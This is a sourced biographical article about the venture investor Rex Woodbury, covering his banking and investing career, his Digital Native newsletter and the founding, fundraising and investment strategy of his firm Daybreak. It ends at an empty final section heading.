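# Rex Woodbury: venture investor, founder of Daybreak and author of Digital Native

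## Education, early jobs and the years at Index Ventures

Rex Woodbury is an American venture capitalist. He founded and runs Daybreak, a small New York firm that invests in companies at or near their beginning, and he writes Digital Native, a newsletter about technology and the people who use it. Daybreak has two partners, and in 2026 Woodbury announced $100 million in new funds for the firm in the Digital Native article *Daybreak*. Before founding Daybreak, he worked in investment banking and late-stage investing, earned a business degree at Stanford, and spent between two and three years at Index Ventures, a large venture firm with offices in San Francisco, London and New York.

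### How venture capital works

Venture capital is investment in young private companies in exchange for shares. Many of these companies fail, so a few large successes must pay for the rest. Woodbury gave an example in September 2023, in an earlier Digital Native essay with the same title, *Daybreak*. An investor who bought 15% of Snap, the maker of Snapchat, in its seed round and kept the whole percentage would have owned $3.6 billion of stock when Snap went public, which implies a company worth $24 billion. Investors rarely keep their whole percentage, though, because each earlier investor owns a smaller part of the company when it issues new shares to raise money. This is called dilution. At 50% dilution, the 15% stake would fall to 7.5%, worth $1.8 billion, which would still make up for a great many failures.

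Companies raise money in rounds. Pre-seed and seed rounds bring in the first outside money, often before the company has a product or revenue, and the first check is the earliest of these investments. Series A, Series B and further lettered rounds follow if the company does well. Growth investing means buying shares in companies that already have substantial revenue and need money to expand. The price in each round implies a post-money valuation, which is what the company is worth just after the investment, including the new money. Someone who pays $1 million for 10% of a company values it at $10 million post-money.

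Most of the money in a venture fund comes from limited partners (LPs), such as pension funds and wealthy families, who do not choose its investments. General partners (GPs) run the fund and choose the investments; a solo GP does so alone. Larger firms also employ investors of other ranks, who prepare deals and spend much of their time on sourcing, the search for founders and companies to invest in. A principal ranks below a partner, and someone with the title of partner is not necessarily a general partner.

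### Dartmouth, Goldman Sachs and TPG

Woodbury comes from Tucson, Arizona, and studied economics at Dartmouth. According to a 2019 Dartmouth alumni profile, he was in the class of 2015, graduated summa cum laude and was a member of Phi Beta Kappa, the academic honour society. His first job was as an analyst at Goldman Sachs. He explained why years later in a Knight-Hennessy Scholars podcast interview, *Venture capital through an anthropological lens*. In his second year he had read an article about the college's valedictorians going to Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and since he had no plan of his own, he concluded that this was where the smartest students went. He remembers doing a lot of financial modelling in the job and learning how to write a good email and handle a meeting.

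He wanted to be on the investing side, and moved to the private equity firm TPG. There he split his time between TPG Growth, the firm's growth investing arm, and The Rise Fund, its social-impact fund, which looks for companies that do some social good as well as make money. By his account, he was in the first class of associates, or junior investors, to work on Rise. The growth side covered consumer, industrial and technology businesses. He learned there to break a mature company down into the two or three things that decide whether it succeeds, such as its market size, timing or competitors. That method requires an existing business to analyze, and he said in the same interview that at the pre-seed and seed stage there is often only the founder to judge.

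Woodbury's official Stanford biography, Knight-Hennessy Scholars' *Rex Woodbury*, credits him with executing Rise's first investment in Latin America, without naming the company, and with leading board diversity initiatives at TPG Growth. It also credits him with launching Y Analytics, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company legally committed to a public purpose) that measures social impact. Dartmouth College describes him as "helping to incubate and launch" the company, while the episode description in Metacast's *#114 Index Ventures's Partner Rex Woodbury* (2022) says he oversaw the launch of TPG's impact measurement tool at the World Economic Forum. Dartmouth's more modest wording seems the safest, since he was less than four years out of college. He rose quickly, and by March 2019 he was chief of staff for TPG Growth and The Rise Fund, as the student newspaper also reported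 in The Dartmouth's *Dartmouth student and alum receive scholarships*.

### Worthy and the Instagram following

Alongside these jobs Woodbury ran a nonprofit, Worthy, which matches LGBTQ people with mentors. The Dartmouth reported in 2019 that he created a similar scheme, the Connect Mentoring Program, as a student and founded Worthy after graduation. In early 2023 he said on the venture capital podcast The Full Ratchet, in *381. The Opportunity in Gen Z, Deciphering Signal From the Noise*, that he had started Worthy in college. He was probably confusing the two programmes, since the newspaper distinguished them and was writing closer to the events. Both universities call him Worthy's founder, but he wrote in Digital Native's *Investing in Beam* that he co-founded it.

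Woodbury told The Full Ratchet that almost everyone who joined Worthy came through Instagram, where he had an audience. The Information, a technology news site, reported that he became an influencer in college and built up 236,000 followers. Posts about his daily life led to paid posts for BMW, Under Armour and Marriott. But Woodbury says the busiest period was around 2015 to 2017, mostly after he graduated. He also promoted LTK, a service that pays people a commission when their followers buy the products they post about. He later called one picture advertising LTK and the department store Nordstrom "cringeworthy". He told Knight-Hennessy Scholars that he is not very proud of his Instagram following, and that at business school he deliberately moved towards Twitter and Substack, where he thought ideas counted for more.

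Worthy was always short of money and looking for grants, which persuaded him that nonprofits are hard to expand. He learned firsthand from the sponsored posts how people make a living from an online audience, and The Information traced his later interest in such businesses to that experience.

### Stanford and the "growth versus rise" dilemma

In 2019 Woodbury entered Stanford's Graduate School of Business as a Knight-Hennessy Scholar. The programme fully funds graduate study at Stanford, and The Dartmouth reported that it accepted 69 of 4,424 applicants that year, or about 1.5%. He had applied to the business school as an undergraduate and to the scholarship later, while at TPG.

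He arrived with what he calls his "growth versus rise" dilemma, named after the two TPG funds. He liked reading about companies like Airbnb and Uber at the time, but the ones an impact fund would count as good for society were hospital systems and businesses that sold to schools. He wanted a career with a social purpose but was not much drawn to the businesses that seemed to offer one. When he won the scholarship, he told Dartmouth College that capitalism was "currently working for the few and not the many", and that he hoped to work out how to redirect it.

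Woodbury tried government first. During his first term, he worked on social innovation policy for Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, but soon decided against government, at least for the near future, because business moved faster and had less bureaucracy. He also worked at two technology companies: Airtable, which makes software for organising data, and Calm, a meditation and sleep app in which TPG had invested. Stanford's biography vaguely credits him with launching "new growth channels and business verticals". At both companies he was on the growth team, which finds new users and is unrelated to growth investing. He described these jobs to The Full Ratchet as a "very brief" spell in operating, and considers himself a lifelong investor.

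The dilemma went away when he changed his definition of impact. He now argues that YouTube is probably the biggest education technology business in the world, and that Shopify and Etsy support millions of small businesses, though nobody classes them as social impact companies. He credits fellow scholars who were doctors, teachers and founders of nonprofits with widening his view. He also remembers interviewing Priscilla Chan, the physician and co-founder of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, and asking her how to weigh deep help for a few people against shallower help for many. He recalls her answering that helping a few people deeply makes it possible to help many. Through her hospital work she had learned that patients were missing care because the trains were unreliable, and a philanthropist could then try to improve the trains.

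A free video lesson that reaches tens of millions of people may well do more good than a company that sells software to a few hundred schools, but the new definition of impact is much looser than the old one. An impact fund tries to measure the good a company does, and Woodbury had helped to launch a company for that purpose. If reach alone makes a company impactful, nearly every large technology company qualifies, including the harmful ones. He partly concedes this. In the interview with The Full Ratchet he called Instagram, YouTube, Amazon and Google the most transformative companies "for better and for worse", without saying whether the good outweighs the harm. Chan's example also counts against the redefinition, since her point was that you have to know individual cases in depth before you can help at scale. The redefinition did settle his own choice of career, because it let him follow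 the companies that interested him and feel that he was doing some good.

### Joining Index Ventures

Index hired Woodbury as an early-stage investor although his résumé pointed to late-stage work, and he partly credits his newsletter for that. The firm was a reasonable place to make the switch because a single team invested out of its seed, venture and growth funds, and it was expanding its early-stage investing. Rumage (2022) reports in *Global VC Firm Index Ventures Opens Office in NYC’s Meatpacking District* that Index announced a $200 million seed fund in 2021, followed by a $300 million one. Woodbury focused on consumer companies and the businesses that supply them with tools.

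Woodbury most likely joined Index before finishing his degree at Stanford's business school, though the date is uncertain. The two-year degree, begun in 2019, would normally have ended in the summer of 2021. Index Ventures' *Building a Better Metaverse with Gather*, from November 2021, places him at the firm's first meeting with a startup's founder "a year ago", which puts him at Index by about late 2020. His age also fits, since The Information profiled him as a 27-year-old principal in San Francisco and he remembers being 27 or 28 at Stanford. He told Knight-Hennessy Scholars that he worked at Index "after GSB", the business school, probably because he thinks of the job as what followed the degree.

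He had become a partner by 9 September 2022, when Metacast listed him under that title. The exact date is unclear. By early 2023 he was working from New York, where Index had announced an office the previous May.

### Four investments

It is hard to credit a venture deal to one person, because firms invest as teams and everyone involved likes to mention the successes. The evidence for Woodbury's role is good for one of his four best-known deals, fair for two and weak for the fourth.

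Gather, which started in May 2020, makes virtual spaces that look like an old video game. Users steer small avatars around an office or a conference hall and video chat with the people they meet, according to Live Design's *Gather Raises $50M in Series B Funding as It Builds its Metaverse*. Index and Sequoia, another large venture firm, led the $50 million round together in November 2021. Index's announcement describes Woodbury and a colleague, Sarah, touring the virtual office with the chief executive, so he was involved from the first meeting. The post also forecast that much of the physical world, including furniture and jobs, would have a digital copy within a decade, which reflected that year's enthusiasm for the metaverse.

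Beam lets online shoppers pick a charity at checkout, and the brand donates a share of the sale, typically 1%. Index led the company's $13.3 million Series A in April 2022, according to Finextra. The firm's post about Beam, *The Infrastructure of Impactful Commerce*, does not name the investors who worked on the deal, so the main evidence of Woodbury's involvement is his essay about it. He wrote there that Beam built on what he had learned at Rise and at Worthy. The model is appealing because a charity gets funding without applying for grants, and a company can grow while providing it. He argued that brands take part because shoppers spend more per order, abandon fewer purchases and come back more often. He gave no figures for these effects, but the model depends on them, since a brand that saw no extra sales would have little reason to keep donating.

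When Woodbury invested in Flagship, he knew first-hand the problem it was trying to solve. The company lets creators, people who earn money from an online audience, open their own web shops without holding any stock. Digital Native's *Flagship and the Future of Creator Commerce* describes how he bought a pair of oven mitts that a creator had chosen for her shop. The manufacturer received and shipped the order as if it had come through its own website, and the creator and Flagship each took a share of the price. The manufacturer pays only when something sells. Index and Sequoia led the seed round together, and Sequoia dates both the company's founding and its own investment to 2022. Woodbury's later Digital Native article *The Future of Creator Commerce* calls Flagship a company he worked closely with as an investor, and Garfinkle's *Rex Woodbury’s Daybreak Ventures unveils $33 million first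 fund* (2025) also connects him with the deal.

Persona, whose software lets businesses check that customers are who they claim to be, has the highest recorded valuation of the four companies, but Woodbury's role in the investment is the least clear. Index led its $50 million Series B in May 2021. The announcement by Index partner Mark Goldberg, *The Identity Layer of the Internet is Getting a Makeover*, names two colleagues, Shardul and Kyle, who had looked into Persona's team with him, but does not mention Woodbury. According to Persona, Goldberg also took the board seat. Garfinkle lists Persona among the investments Woodbury worked on, and Woodbury counts it among companies he has "worked with", which could mean he helped it after Index invested. This is too little evidence to credit him with choosing the investment. By May 2025, Persona had reached a $2 billion valuation in a round that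 Index also joined, the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) reported.

### The case for rebuilding business services

Woodbury also helped run Index's TikTok account, which featured founders' stories and advice for entrepreneurs and had about 53,000 followers by September 2023. The job was unusual for a venture investor, but it fit his main argument in those years, which was about people who make their living online.

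Woodbury told The Information that everything America had built for small businesses and startups "needs to be rebuilt for solopreneurs, for creators". A solopreneur is someone who runs a business alone. He told The Full Ratchet that people in their teens and twenties had little reason to trust a conventional employer, because they had watched their parents lose jobs in the Great Recession and then lived through the pandemic and another downturn themselves. He also argued that the internet had given them more alternatives. Someone leaving school could write a paid newsletter, stream video games, make games for Roblox or sell design templates. He expected many people to live off several small incomes instead of one salary.

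Woodbury thought the services available to creators were still poor. His Flagship essay describes creators who depend on one-off sponsorships, cannot see who buys through their links and do not always know what percentage they earn. Brands pay large sums upfront and struggle to tell what they got for the money. He thought a company that fixed this for millions of one-person businesses could become very large, as Shopify had by serving small shops.

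The complaints about sponsorship are convincing, partly because he had done the work. His evidence that many people will live this way is weaker. He cites a record 5.4 million applications to start a business in the United States in 2021 and a finding that 62% of Gen Z want to start one. But an application is not yet a business, and he acknowledges that the pandemic inflated the number. Wanting to start a company at 20 is also weak evidence of how someone will earn a living at 35. He describes creators' incomes as volatile and capped, which could just as well explain why most people would keep a salary. He also had a stake in the answer, since Index owned part of a company that sold these services.

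Woodbury left Index in 2023 to start Daybreak, which he announced just after Labor Day. A year later, in a Digital Native progress report also titled *Daybreak*, he wrote that he had started the firm "last summer", so his last day at Index was probably in the summer of 2023.

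## The Digital Native newsletter: how it began, grew and brings in investments

Woodbury arrived at Stanford hoping to invest in early-stage startups. But he told Knight-Hennessy Scholars that recruiters looked at his years at TPG and suggested he join a growth team and build financial models, which was the work he wanted to leave. So he started Digital Native, an email newsletter on Substack, to publish his ideas about young companies. He planned to publish every week and outwork other people, hoping that someone would read the essays and see an early-stage investor "trapped in a private equity resume".

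Woodbury had worked at Goldman Sachs and TPG, where he remembers nobody having a Twitter account. A newsletter would not have helped TPG win a deal, because sellers ran auctions that were decided on price. Venture capital already had a tradition of investors who blogged, and he grew up reading Fred Wilson of Union Square Ventures and Bill Gurley and Sarah Tavel of Benchmark. When he announced Daybreak in Digital Native in 2023, he said Wilson and Gurley were part of the reason he started writing.

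Woodbury thinks he started Digital Native in his first year at Stanford, and Garfinkle dates it to 2020, so he most likely started it in the first half of that year. By his account, Index looked past his résumé and decided that he had good ideas and could do early-stage work. Woodbury is the only source for this. He was probably at Index by about late 2020, when the newsletter was less than a year old, and Garfinkle writes that he built up its readership while there. If Digital Native helped persuade Index, it was probably as a sample of his thinking and not because it was popular.

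### What a typical essay looks like

The newsletter is named after "digital natives", the generation that grew up with the internet, and usually covers how people and technology change each other. In *Keeping Up with the Gen Zs* (2024), for example, Woodbury gives his formula: "Technology shift + behavior shift = opportunity." A new technology makes a product possible, a change in how people live makes them want it, and a startup that arrives when both are happening can become very large.

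He gives three past examples. Robinhood, the share-trading app, combined the smartphone with young people's wish to manage their own money after the Great Recession. Instagram combined better phone cameras with a new willingness to live in public. Figma makes browser-based design software. It relied on WebGL, a 2011 technology for drawing interactive graphics in web browsers, when more people were doing some design work.

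Woodbury takes generative AI as today's technology shift and looks for behaviour among young people to pair with it, starting with self-expression. His main example is the singer Chappell Roan, whose rise from near obscurity to stardom in 2024 he illustrates with a chart of her Spotify growth. He argues that the internet had already let people show their work to the world, and that AI now lets them make much more of it. When he tried Suno, an AI music generator, it turned his one-line request for a sad synth pop song into a full track within seconds. As evidence of the market, he cites Canva, a design tool for non-designers, which had $2.3 billion in yearly revenue and 185 million monthly users. He concludes that there will be an explosion in creative tools.

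The rest of the essay does the same, more briefly, for social products, money, health and climate. On climate, Woodbury cites a LinkedIn study in which nearly two-thirds of Gen Z wanted a "green job" within five years, though only 1 in 20 Gen Z workers had the skills for one. He suggests that businesses offering online vocational courses or job marketplaces could close the gap. The essay gives founders a fairly good idea of what he would like to fund.

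The formula explains past successes better than it predicts new ones. Robinhood, Instagram and Figma had already succeeded when Woodbury wrote, and he does not count the startups that fitted the same shifts but failed. Some of his evidence about behaviour is also weak. One pop star's streaming figures are little evidence of how a generation behaves, and he concedes that a Google survey he uses, based mostly on interviews with a handful of young people, was not particularly scientific. He discloses that all four startups he gives as examples of social products are in Daybreak's portfolio, but the essay still partly advertises his investments.

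Other issues are interviews, company profiles, yearly predictions or lists of charts. Woodbury told Knight-Hennessy Scholars that he picks subjects by following his interests. If several founders he meets are building AI tools for lawyers, for example, he looks into why and may write about it, which leads him to meet more of them. He dislikes the cautious writing he sees from other investors and would rather take a position and be wrong. At the time, he had just published his forecasts for the coming year and cheerfully expected half of them to be wrong. Reletter's directory page for *Digital Native* lists an issue in which he graded his predictions for 2025.

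### From Gen Z and shopping to AI

The early essays tended to be about youth and internet culture. Woodbury's *Lil Nas X Is Gen Z's Defining Icon* (2021) describes the rapper's rise from his sister's couch to a record run at number one, and presents his fluency online as typical of his generation. Later that year, *What Happens When You're the Investment* (2021) introduced an article Woodbury had written for The Atlantic about social tokens and Web3. Social tokens let fans invest in a person, and Web3 is the idea of an internet whose users own parts of it through crypto tokens.

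Digital Native has since shifted towards AI, as two 12-post stretches of Woodbury's archive show. The stretch from early 2023 has three posts on retail (one of them combining the other two), two on the creator-shopping company Flagship, two on health and one on what Gen Z thinks about work and college. Only one is mainly about AI, though two more mention AI or ChatGPT in their subtitles. In the stretch from January to July 2026, six of the 12 posts name AI or AI agents in their titles or subtitles, and another is an interview with a robot. None of the titles mention Gen Z or shopping. One post still covers internet culture, on how things go viral, but it is partly about what AI does to marketing departments.

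The lists of popular posts also support this, though a little less strongly. In June 2026, Woodbury's home page showed six "Most Popular" posts, and three were about AI: an explanation of large language models from 2023 and two pieces from February 2025, on finding customers and on ideas for billion-dollar companies. The others were a set of charts, an interview about Duolingo's TikTok account and an essay on America's health craze. Woodbury's welcome page recommends ten of the most-read pieces, about four of which are mainly about AI. These lists favour posts that went out to a larger audience, so the lack of posts from before 2023 on the home page is unsurprising. The home page also has none from after February 2025, which is more surprising because the audience was largest then.

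The newsletter's formula of pairing the newest technology with the newest behaviour has hardly changed. The technology was Web3 in 2021, AI and mixed reality headsets in September 2023, and AI alone by 2024. Woodbury was right that AI would matter enormously, but a writer who always follows this formula will also pick up some fads. Web3 appears in none of the 24 titles from 2023 and 2026.

### How many people read it

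Nearly all the audience figures come from Woodbury. The earliest below is from the banner of Woodbury's *Why the Tech Pessimists Are Wrong* (2023).

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 40,000 | weekly readers | Woodbury |
| September 2023 | 50,000 | weekly readers | Digital Native |
| September 2024 | 60,000 | weekly readers | Digital Native |
| March 2025 | more than 65,000 | subscribers | Garfinkle |
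| September 2025 | more than 70,000 | both terms | Digital Native |
| June 2026 | more than 70,000 | weekly readers | Digital Native |

From September 2023 to September 2025 the newsletter gained about 10,000 people a year, an increase of 20% in the first year and 17% in the second. Woodbury told Knight-Hennessy Scholars that growth had been "very linear", and these figures support this, although the newsletter grew somewhat faster before September 2023.

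The banner still said "70,000+" in June 2026, but the audience may have kept growing. The figure seems to be updated in steps of 10,000, and at the earlier pace the audience would have reached only about 77,000 or 78,000 by then.

A bigger problem is that Woodbury gives the same figure for subscribers and weekly readers. In September 2025 he cited more than 70,000 weekly readers in the banner and more than 70,000 subscribers in the text below it, from which he concluded that 70,000 people were reading. Few mailing lists are read by every subscriber, because many people leave emails unopened. The figure is most likely the size of the list, so the weekly readership is probably smaller, but he gives no open rate to estimate it with. He was more doubtful in early 2023, when he told The Full Ratchet that a newsletter can feel like something sent "out into the void", with no way to know who is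 reading.

### Is it still weekly?

Woodbury promised in September 2023 to keep writing long pieces "week in and week out", and he roughly did so for more than two years. Reletter counted 278 issues by about December 2025, all of them free, and the most recent ones were a week apart. A newsletter that began in early 2020 and never missed a week would have had about 300, so Woodbury slightly exaggerated when he claimed in late 2025 to have written it every week for six years.

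Woodbury published less often in 2026. The archive has 12 posts from that year, dated 28 January to 22 July, or one every 16 days on average. He published about once a week from 11 March to 1 April, but more than five weeks passed between the posts of 19 May and 26 June. By June he had cut the word "weekly" from the newsletter's description, though the next line was still an invitation to join its "weekly readers". In August the welcome page still advertised a piece every Wednesday morning.

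The July post, *The Post-Agentic Founder* (2026), carries Woodbury's byline, but according to the post, his partner at Daybreak, Jared Newman, wrote the essay for a letter to the firm's LPs. It was the newest entry in the archive on 10 August 2026, and no later post has been found, though this doesn't prove that Woodbury has stopped writing the newsletter.

Woodbury has not explained the slowdown, but he spent part of those months on a new fund and a new office, which is probably enough to explain it. In late 2025 he had told Knight-Hennessy Scholars that he would love to have a team for the newsletter, and Newman's essay may be a first step towards sharing the work. The frequency matters because of how he thinks the newsletter helps Daybreak.

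### How an essay can lead to an investment

Woodbury calls his approach to finding investments "manufacturing serendipity", by which he means raising the odds of a lucky meeting. Suppose he publishes an essay on AI in healthcare, and someone who knows him reads it. Some weeks later that person meets a founder raising money for a healthcare company, remembers the essay, and introduces the founder to Woodbury. He may then hear about the company before most other investors do.

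Woodbury wrote in his September 2024 Digital Native update that many of his referrals come about in this way. Reading an essay reminds people that Daybreak exists and shows them what sort of founder to refer. People forget, which is why he has put so much emphasis on writing every week.

Woodbury wrote in his September 2025 update in Digital Native that two of that year's investments had come from readers who replied to essays. One had replied to *How AI Changes Customer Acquisition*, from February, and the other to *The Third Workforce*, an April essay on AI agents as a new kind of labour. This is the most specific evidence that the newsletter produces deals, but he did not name the companies or make clear whether the readers were the founders themselves or people who knew them. He also gave no total for the year, though Daybreak had made ten investments in its first 12 months, and at that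 pace two would be a sizeable share. It is also unclear whether he would have met the same founders anyway, through friends or other investors, or whether these companies will do better than the rest.

Jade Hua, a cofounder of the resale company Hoop, describes a different benefit, and hers is the only account here from a founder Woodbury backed. He had been writing about resale for years before they began to work together. Hua told Garfinkle that his blog shows founders and LPs that he is thinking about the future and "not just reacting to trends". She said that because of the writing, he already knows a good deal about a founder's problem when they first meet, which makes him easier to trust. She was describing why a founder might choose Woodbury over another investor, and did not say that an essay brought them together. She also had reason to speak well of her own investor in an article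 announcing his fund.

The newsletter also helps companies after Woodbury has invested. In 2023 he called its readers a key source of early customers and hires, and said some of his companies had found their first engineers and test users among them. The September 2025 update includes an appeal for engineers in New York and San Francisco, and a note that most of the companies hiring would pay $20,000 for a successful introduction.

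Woodbury wrote in 2024 that an investor probably cannot rely on content alone, and that he depends largely on referrals from founders, other investors and angels (individuals investing their own money). A year later he added that writing is better for maintaining a good network than for creating one. That fits his own case, since he already had contacts from Stanford and Index when he started Daybreak. A newcomer with a similar newsletter but no such contacts would probably get fewer introductions.

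## Daybreak: how the firm was founded, financed and run

Woodbury announced Daybreak in Digital Native in September 2023, during a downturn in the technology industry, and gave three reasons for starting a firm anyway. The first two, which followed his newsletter's formula, were that young people had new habits and that AI was making new products possible. He thought mixed reality headsets might do the same by about 2025. The third was that the downturn would free up talent, because companies that had overhired during the pandemic would shrink or close, and some of their staff would start their own companies.

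As evidence for the talent argument, he cited Uber, Instagram, Slack and Stripe, which all started between 2009 and 2013, in the years after the Great Recession. He thought 2024 to 2028 could be just as good for seed investors. These examples show that great companies can start in a weak economy, but not that they do so more often. Amazon and Google, which he also mentions, date from the boom of the 1990s, and he gives smartphones and cloud computing much of the credit for the later companies. AI was probably his best reason. The downturn has since ended. The law firm Cravath's newsletter *Venture Capital & Growth Equity Insights* (2026) reports record venture activity in the first half of 2026, with $412.7 billion of US deals, though about 88% of that went into rounds of $100 million or more.

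In the announcement, Woodbury quoted a mentor at Index who said it was probably the best time in 15 years to launch an early-stage fund. When he retold the story in Digital Native in March 2025, the mentor said it was probably the worst time in 15 years to raise a fund and the best to invest one. If both accounts describe the same conversation, the one he published while looking for investors left out the remark about raising a fund.

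### The promise to help with distribution

Founders with several offers want more than money from an investor, and Woodbury decided he could help them most with distribution, or getting a product to customers. He thought this had become harder because Apple's privacy changes had made online advertising less effective, large technology companies could push new products to their existing users, and people were starting to ask chatbots for things they used to search for. Daybreak would help founders with branding, sales plans and product features that lead users to bring in others. He also set up a network of experts who had run marketing or sales at companies such as Notion and Figma.

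Woodbury doesn't mention the expert network in the five progress reports he published from spring 2024 to June 2026, and his examples of help are mostly about hiring. In September 2025 he wrote in Digital Native that Daybreak had helped four companies find key staff in the past month, including a head of product and a founding engineer. In June 2026 he counted a few dozen customers and hires over 12 months. He had acknowledged earlier that recruiting is the easiest kind of help to measure, so the reports may understate other kinds.

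### Raising the first fund in public

US venture funds usually can't advertise for investors, so most firms say nothing about a fund until they have finished raising it. Rule 506(c) of the securities regulations allows advertising if every investor is accredited, which generally means having a high income or substantial wealth. The fund has to verify this, and Woodbury wrote in Digital Native in spring 2024 that every investor in his fund signed a certification letter. He presented his decision to raise the fund publicly as a matter of openness in a secretive industry. It also let him raise money from his readers, whom he invited to apply through a Google Form.

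Daybreak's fund first sold stakes to investors on 17 November 2023, according to a Form D, the notice of a private offering, that Daybreak Ventures (2025) filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. By 10 February 2025 the fund had sold $33.1 million of a planned $35 million to 81 investors, an average of about $409,000 each. This matches the $33 million fund that Woodbury announced on 14 March 2025. Woodbury signed the form, but it is better evidence than a newsletter because lying to the regulator is a crime.

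The five largest investors were two family offices, which manage the money of wealthy families, and three funds of funds, which invest in other funds. Garfinkle names Screendoor, Spheres, Atacama Ventures and Reference Capital among the LPs, but the amount each invested is not public. Woodbury got first meetings easily but struggled to get commitments. A fund may accept money on three or four closing dates, and an LP who waits for the last one can see which companies it has already backed. He therefore took money from the first willing LPs and started investing it. He had backed eight companies by spring 2024 and ten by that September, when he described the fundraising in Digital Native.

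The directory Everything Startups says Woodbury founded the firm in 2025, and Private Equity List's *Daybreak Ventures* gives the launch date of the firm's latest fund as 14 March 2025, the day of Garfinkle's article. These directories most likely mistook the date of the publicity for the start date. The filing may have added to the confusion, because it covers two partnerships, the main fund formed in 2023 and a parallel one formed in 2025.

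### The $100 million announced in 2026

On 26 June 2026 Woodbury announced in Digital Native that Daybreak had $100 million in new money, with $75 million for a second main fund and $25 million for Daybreak Meridian, which he calls an "opportunistic vehicle". He does not explain what Meridian will buy, but he wants Daybreak to keep backing its companies as they grow, so Meridian is probably for larger, later investments in the best of them. Private Equity List now puts the firm's total assets at $100 million, but this leaves out the first fund. With it, the total is about $133 million.

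No Form D has turned up for the second fund or for Meridian, so Woodbury is the only source for these amounts. Daybreak Ventures (2026) filed one in April for a separate company, Daybreak Ventures Opportunities 2, which had sold nothing yet and stated no fundraising target. The offering relies on Rule 506(b), the usual rule, which forbids advertising. The new company may be a vehicle for investing in a single business, and nothing in the filing connects it with Meridian.

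### The fund arithmetic

Woodbury often tells limited partners and other investors to "trust the math". In his September 2025 example, a $35 million fund has $30 million left after fees and invests $1 million in each of 30 companies. At a $10 million post-money valuation, each investment buys 10% of the company, which dilution halves to 5% by the time the company is sold or goes public. He assumes 22 companies return nothing and the other eight do well or very well.

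The fund then returns 6.3 times its size, or about $220 million. Since it owns 5% of each company, the eight successes must be worth about $4.4 billion in total. Nearly half of the money comes from one of them, so that company must be worth about $2 billion. Woodbury then changes only the entry price, from $10 million to $40 million.

| | $10 million valuation | $40 million valuation |
|---|---|---|
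| Stake bought for $1 million | 10% | 2.5% |
| Stake after dilution | 5% | 1.25% |
| Money returned | about $220 million | about $55 million |
| Multiple of the fund | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Multiple without the best company | 3.4 | about 0.9 |

He does not give the last figure, but it follows from his numbers. A fund that pays $40 million needs its best company to break even, while one that pays $10 million could more than triple its money without it. Even the 1.6 is poor, at about 5% a year over ten years. These figures are gross, before the firm takes its share of the profits. If that share is the usual 20%, the LPs would get about 5.2 times their money instead of 6.3.

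The example assumes that Woodbury picks much better than average. He cites a 2021 study by AngelList, a platform for startup investing, in which about 1 in 40 seed-stage startups reached a $1 billion valuation. He suspects that this rate is too high because the data came from a boom. If 30 companies each had a 1 in 40 chance independently, the fund would have a 47% chance of owning none that reached $1 billion, let alone $2 billion. The chance of owning two or more would be about 17%.

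Real outcomes can be even more lopsided than his example. Garfinkle (2026), in *How David Tisch's BoxGroup turned a $750K bet on Cursor*, reports that BoxGroup, another early-stage investor, made $1 billion from a $750,000 investment in the AI coding company Cursor. Daybreak was investing the same amount per company in early 2024, and $1 billion is about 30 times the size of its first fund.

One weakness of the price comparison is that it assumes expensive startups turn out no better than cheap ones. A startup may cost $40 million because several good investors think it is unusually promising. Paying four times as much could be worth it if such companies end up worth four times as much on average, which would make up for the smaller stake. Woodbury argues that it is hard to return a fund with 1% of a company, but 1% of a $10 billion company is $100 million, or three times Daybreak's first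 fund. His rule makes most sense for investors who can't tell which expensive companies deserve their price, and at this stage probably almost no one can.

Daybreak seems to have followed the rule, at least early on. In the first quarter of 2024 it made three investments of $750,000 each for an average stake of 9.2%, which implies a valuation of about $8 million. Woodbury has not published the same figures for later quarters. In his July 2026 introduction to an extract from a letter to LPs, he said seed prices were high.

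### What Daybreak invests in

In September 2025, about 70% of Daybreak's portfolio was selling to businesses and about 30% to consumers, a split Woodbury thought was about right. The firm is easy to mistake for a consumer fund because many of his earlier essays were about Gen Z and shopping, but he had warned in the 2023 announcement that the word "consumer" could be limiting. His interest in how people behave still shapes Daybreak's investments, though the companies' customers are often clinics, law firms or farms.

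Barnwell, for example, helps farmers monitor their animals for disease and stop it spreading, which became more urgent with bird flu. Parambil automates legal work. Woodbury says he introduced the two founders of a resale company in the portfolio, probably Hoop, to each other. Investors rarely get involved that early, and he says Daybreak typically invests before anyone has written code.

Sandstone, a legal AI company, has raised the most of these four on the available figures. Startup Intros' *Daybreak Ventures* lists Woodbury among the investors in its $10 million seed round of January 2026, and in June he announced that Lightspeed, a large venture firm, had led a $30 million Series A. If Sandstone sold around a fifth of its shares in the seed round, as startups often do, it was valued at about $50 million, and $1 million would have bought only 2%. Daybreak may well have invested earlier,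 at a lower price, but the terms are not public.

At first Woodbury chose companies by theme as well as by founder. In spring 2024 he had five themes, including health, sustainability and job creation, and said Daybreak looked for companies that make life better for the next generation. By June 2026 he called the firm "fairly sector-agnostic". It now looks for ideas that could bring in more than $1 billion in revenue, and founders who are enthusiastic about AI and work quickly. A very large range of businesses could meet these criteria, including some that the earlier themes would have ruled out.

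Woodbury has always said that the founder matters more than the theme. He asks founders what they need to build in the next six months, and what they will have built in five years if everything goes well. He also looks for determination, and gives the example of two founders who lost all their revenue in the pandemic, found a new kind of customer and rebuilt to over $1 million in annual revenue within a year. The July 2026 letter adds a preference for founders who become more capable as AI models improve. These founders spend a lot of time with users, can direct many AI agents at once and switch between models instead of relying on one.

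In September 2024 Woodbury also reported the gender and race of these founders. Women led 5 of the 10 companies, a Black chief executive led one, and 8 of the 17 founders were not white. By comparison, he said, companies led by women raise less than 3% of venture capital. He argued that the industry can't improve what it doesn't measure, and promised to keep reporting the figures to LPs. He left the figures out of his public updates in 2025 and 2026, so readers can't tell whether the larger portfolio is as diverse.

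### From one partner to two

Woodbury ran Daybreak as a solo general partner for more than two years. When he told one of his limited partners that he worried about splitting his time between investing and fundraising, the limited partner said it would keep him up "the rest of your career". In September 2025 he said that he wanted the firm to outlive him and that he would add another investor within a quarter or two.

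Jared Newman joined Daybreak as a partner in the first half of 2026. *Jared Newman*, from the venture firm Canaan, describes him as an investor in financial technology and consumer startups there since 2019, and at betaworks Ventures before that. He studied statistics and English at Yale. Woodbury says he and Newman work founders' hours, and that Newman once helped a founder get out of jury duty.

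The two now have an office in SoHo, where some of the founders they back also work. In June 2026 they were looking for someone to run daily operations. Woodbury plans to add about one partner per fund until the firm has three to five. He still seems to be in charge on paper, since the April 2026 filing lists him as the only manager of the company that controls Daybreak's investment vehicles.

### Do small funds do better?

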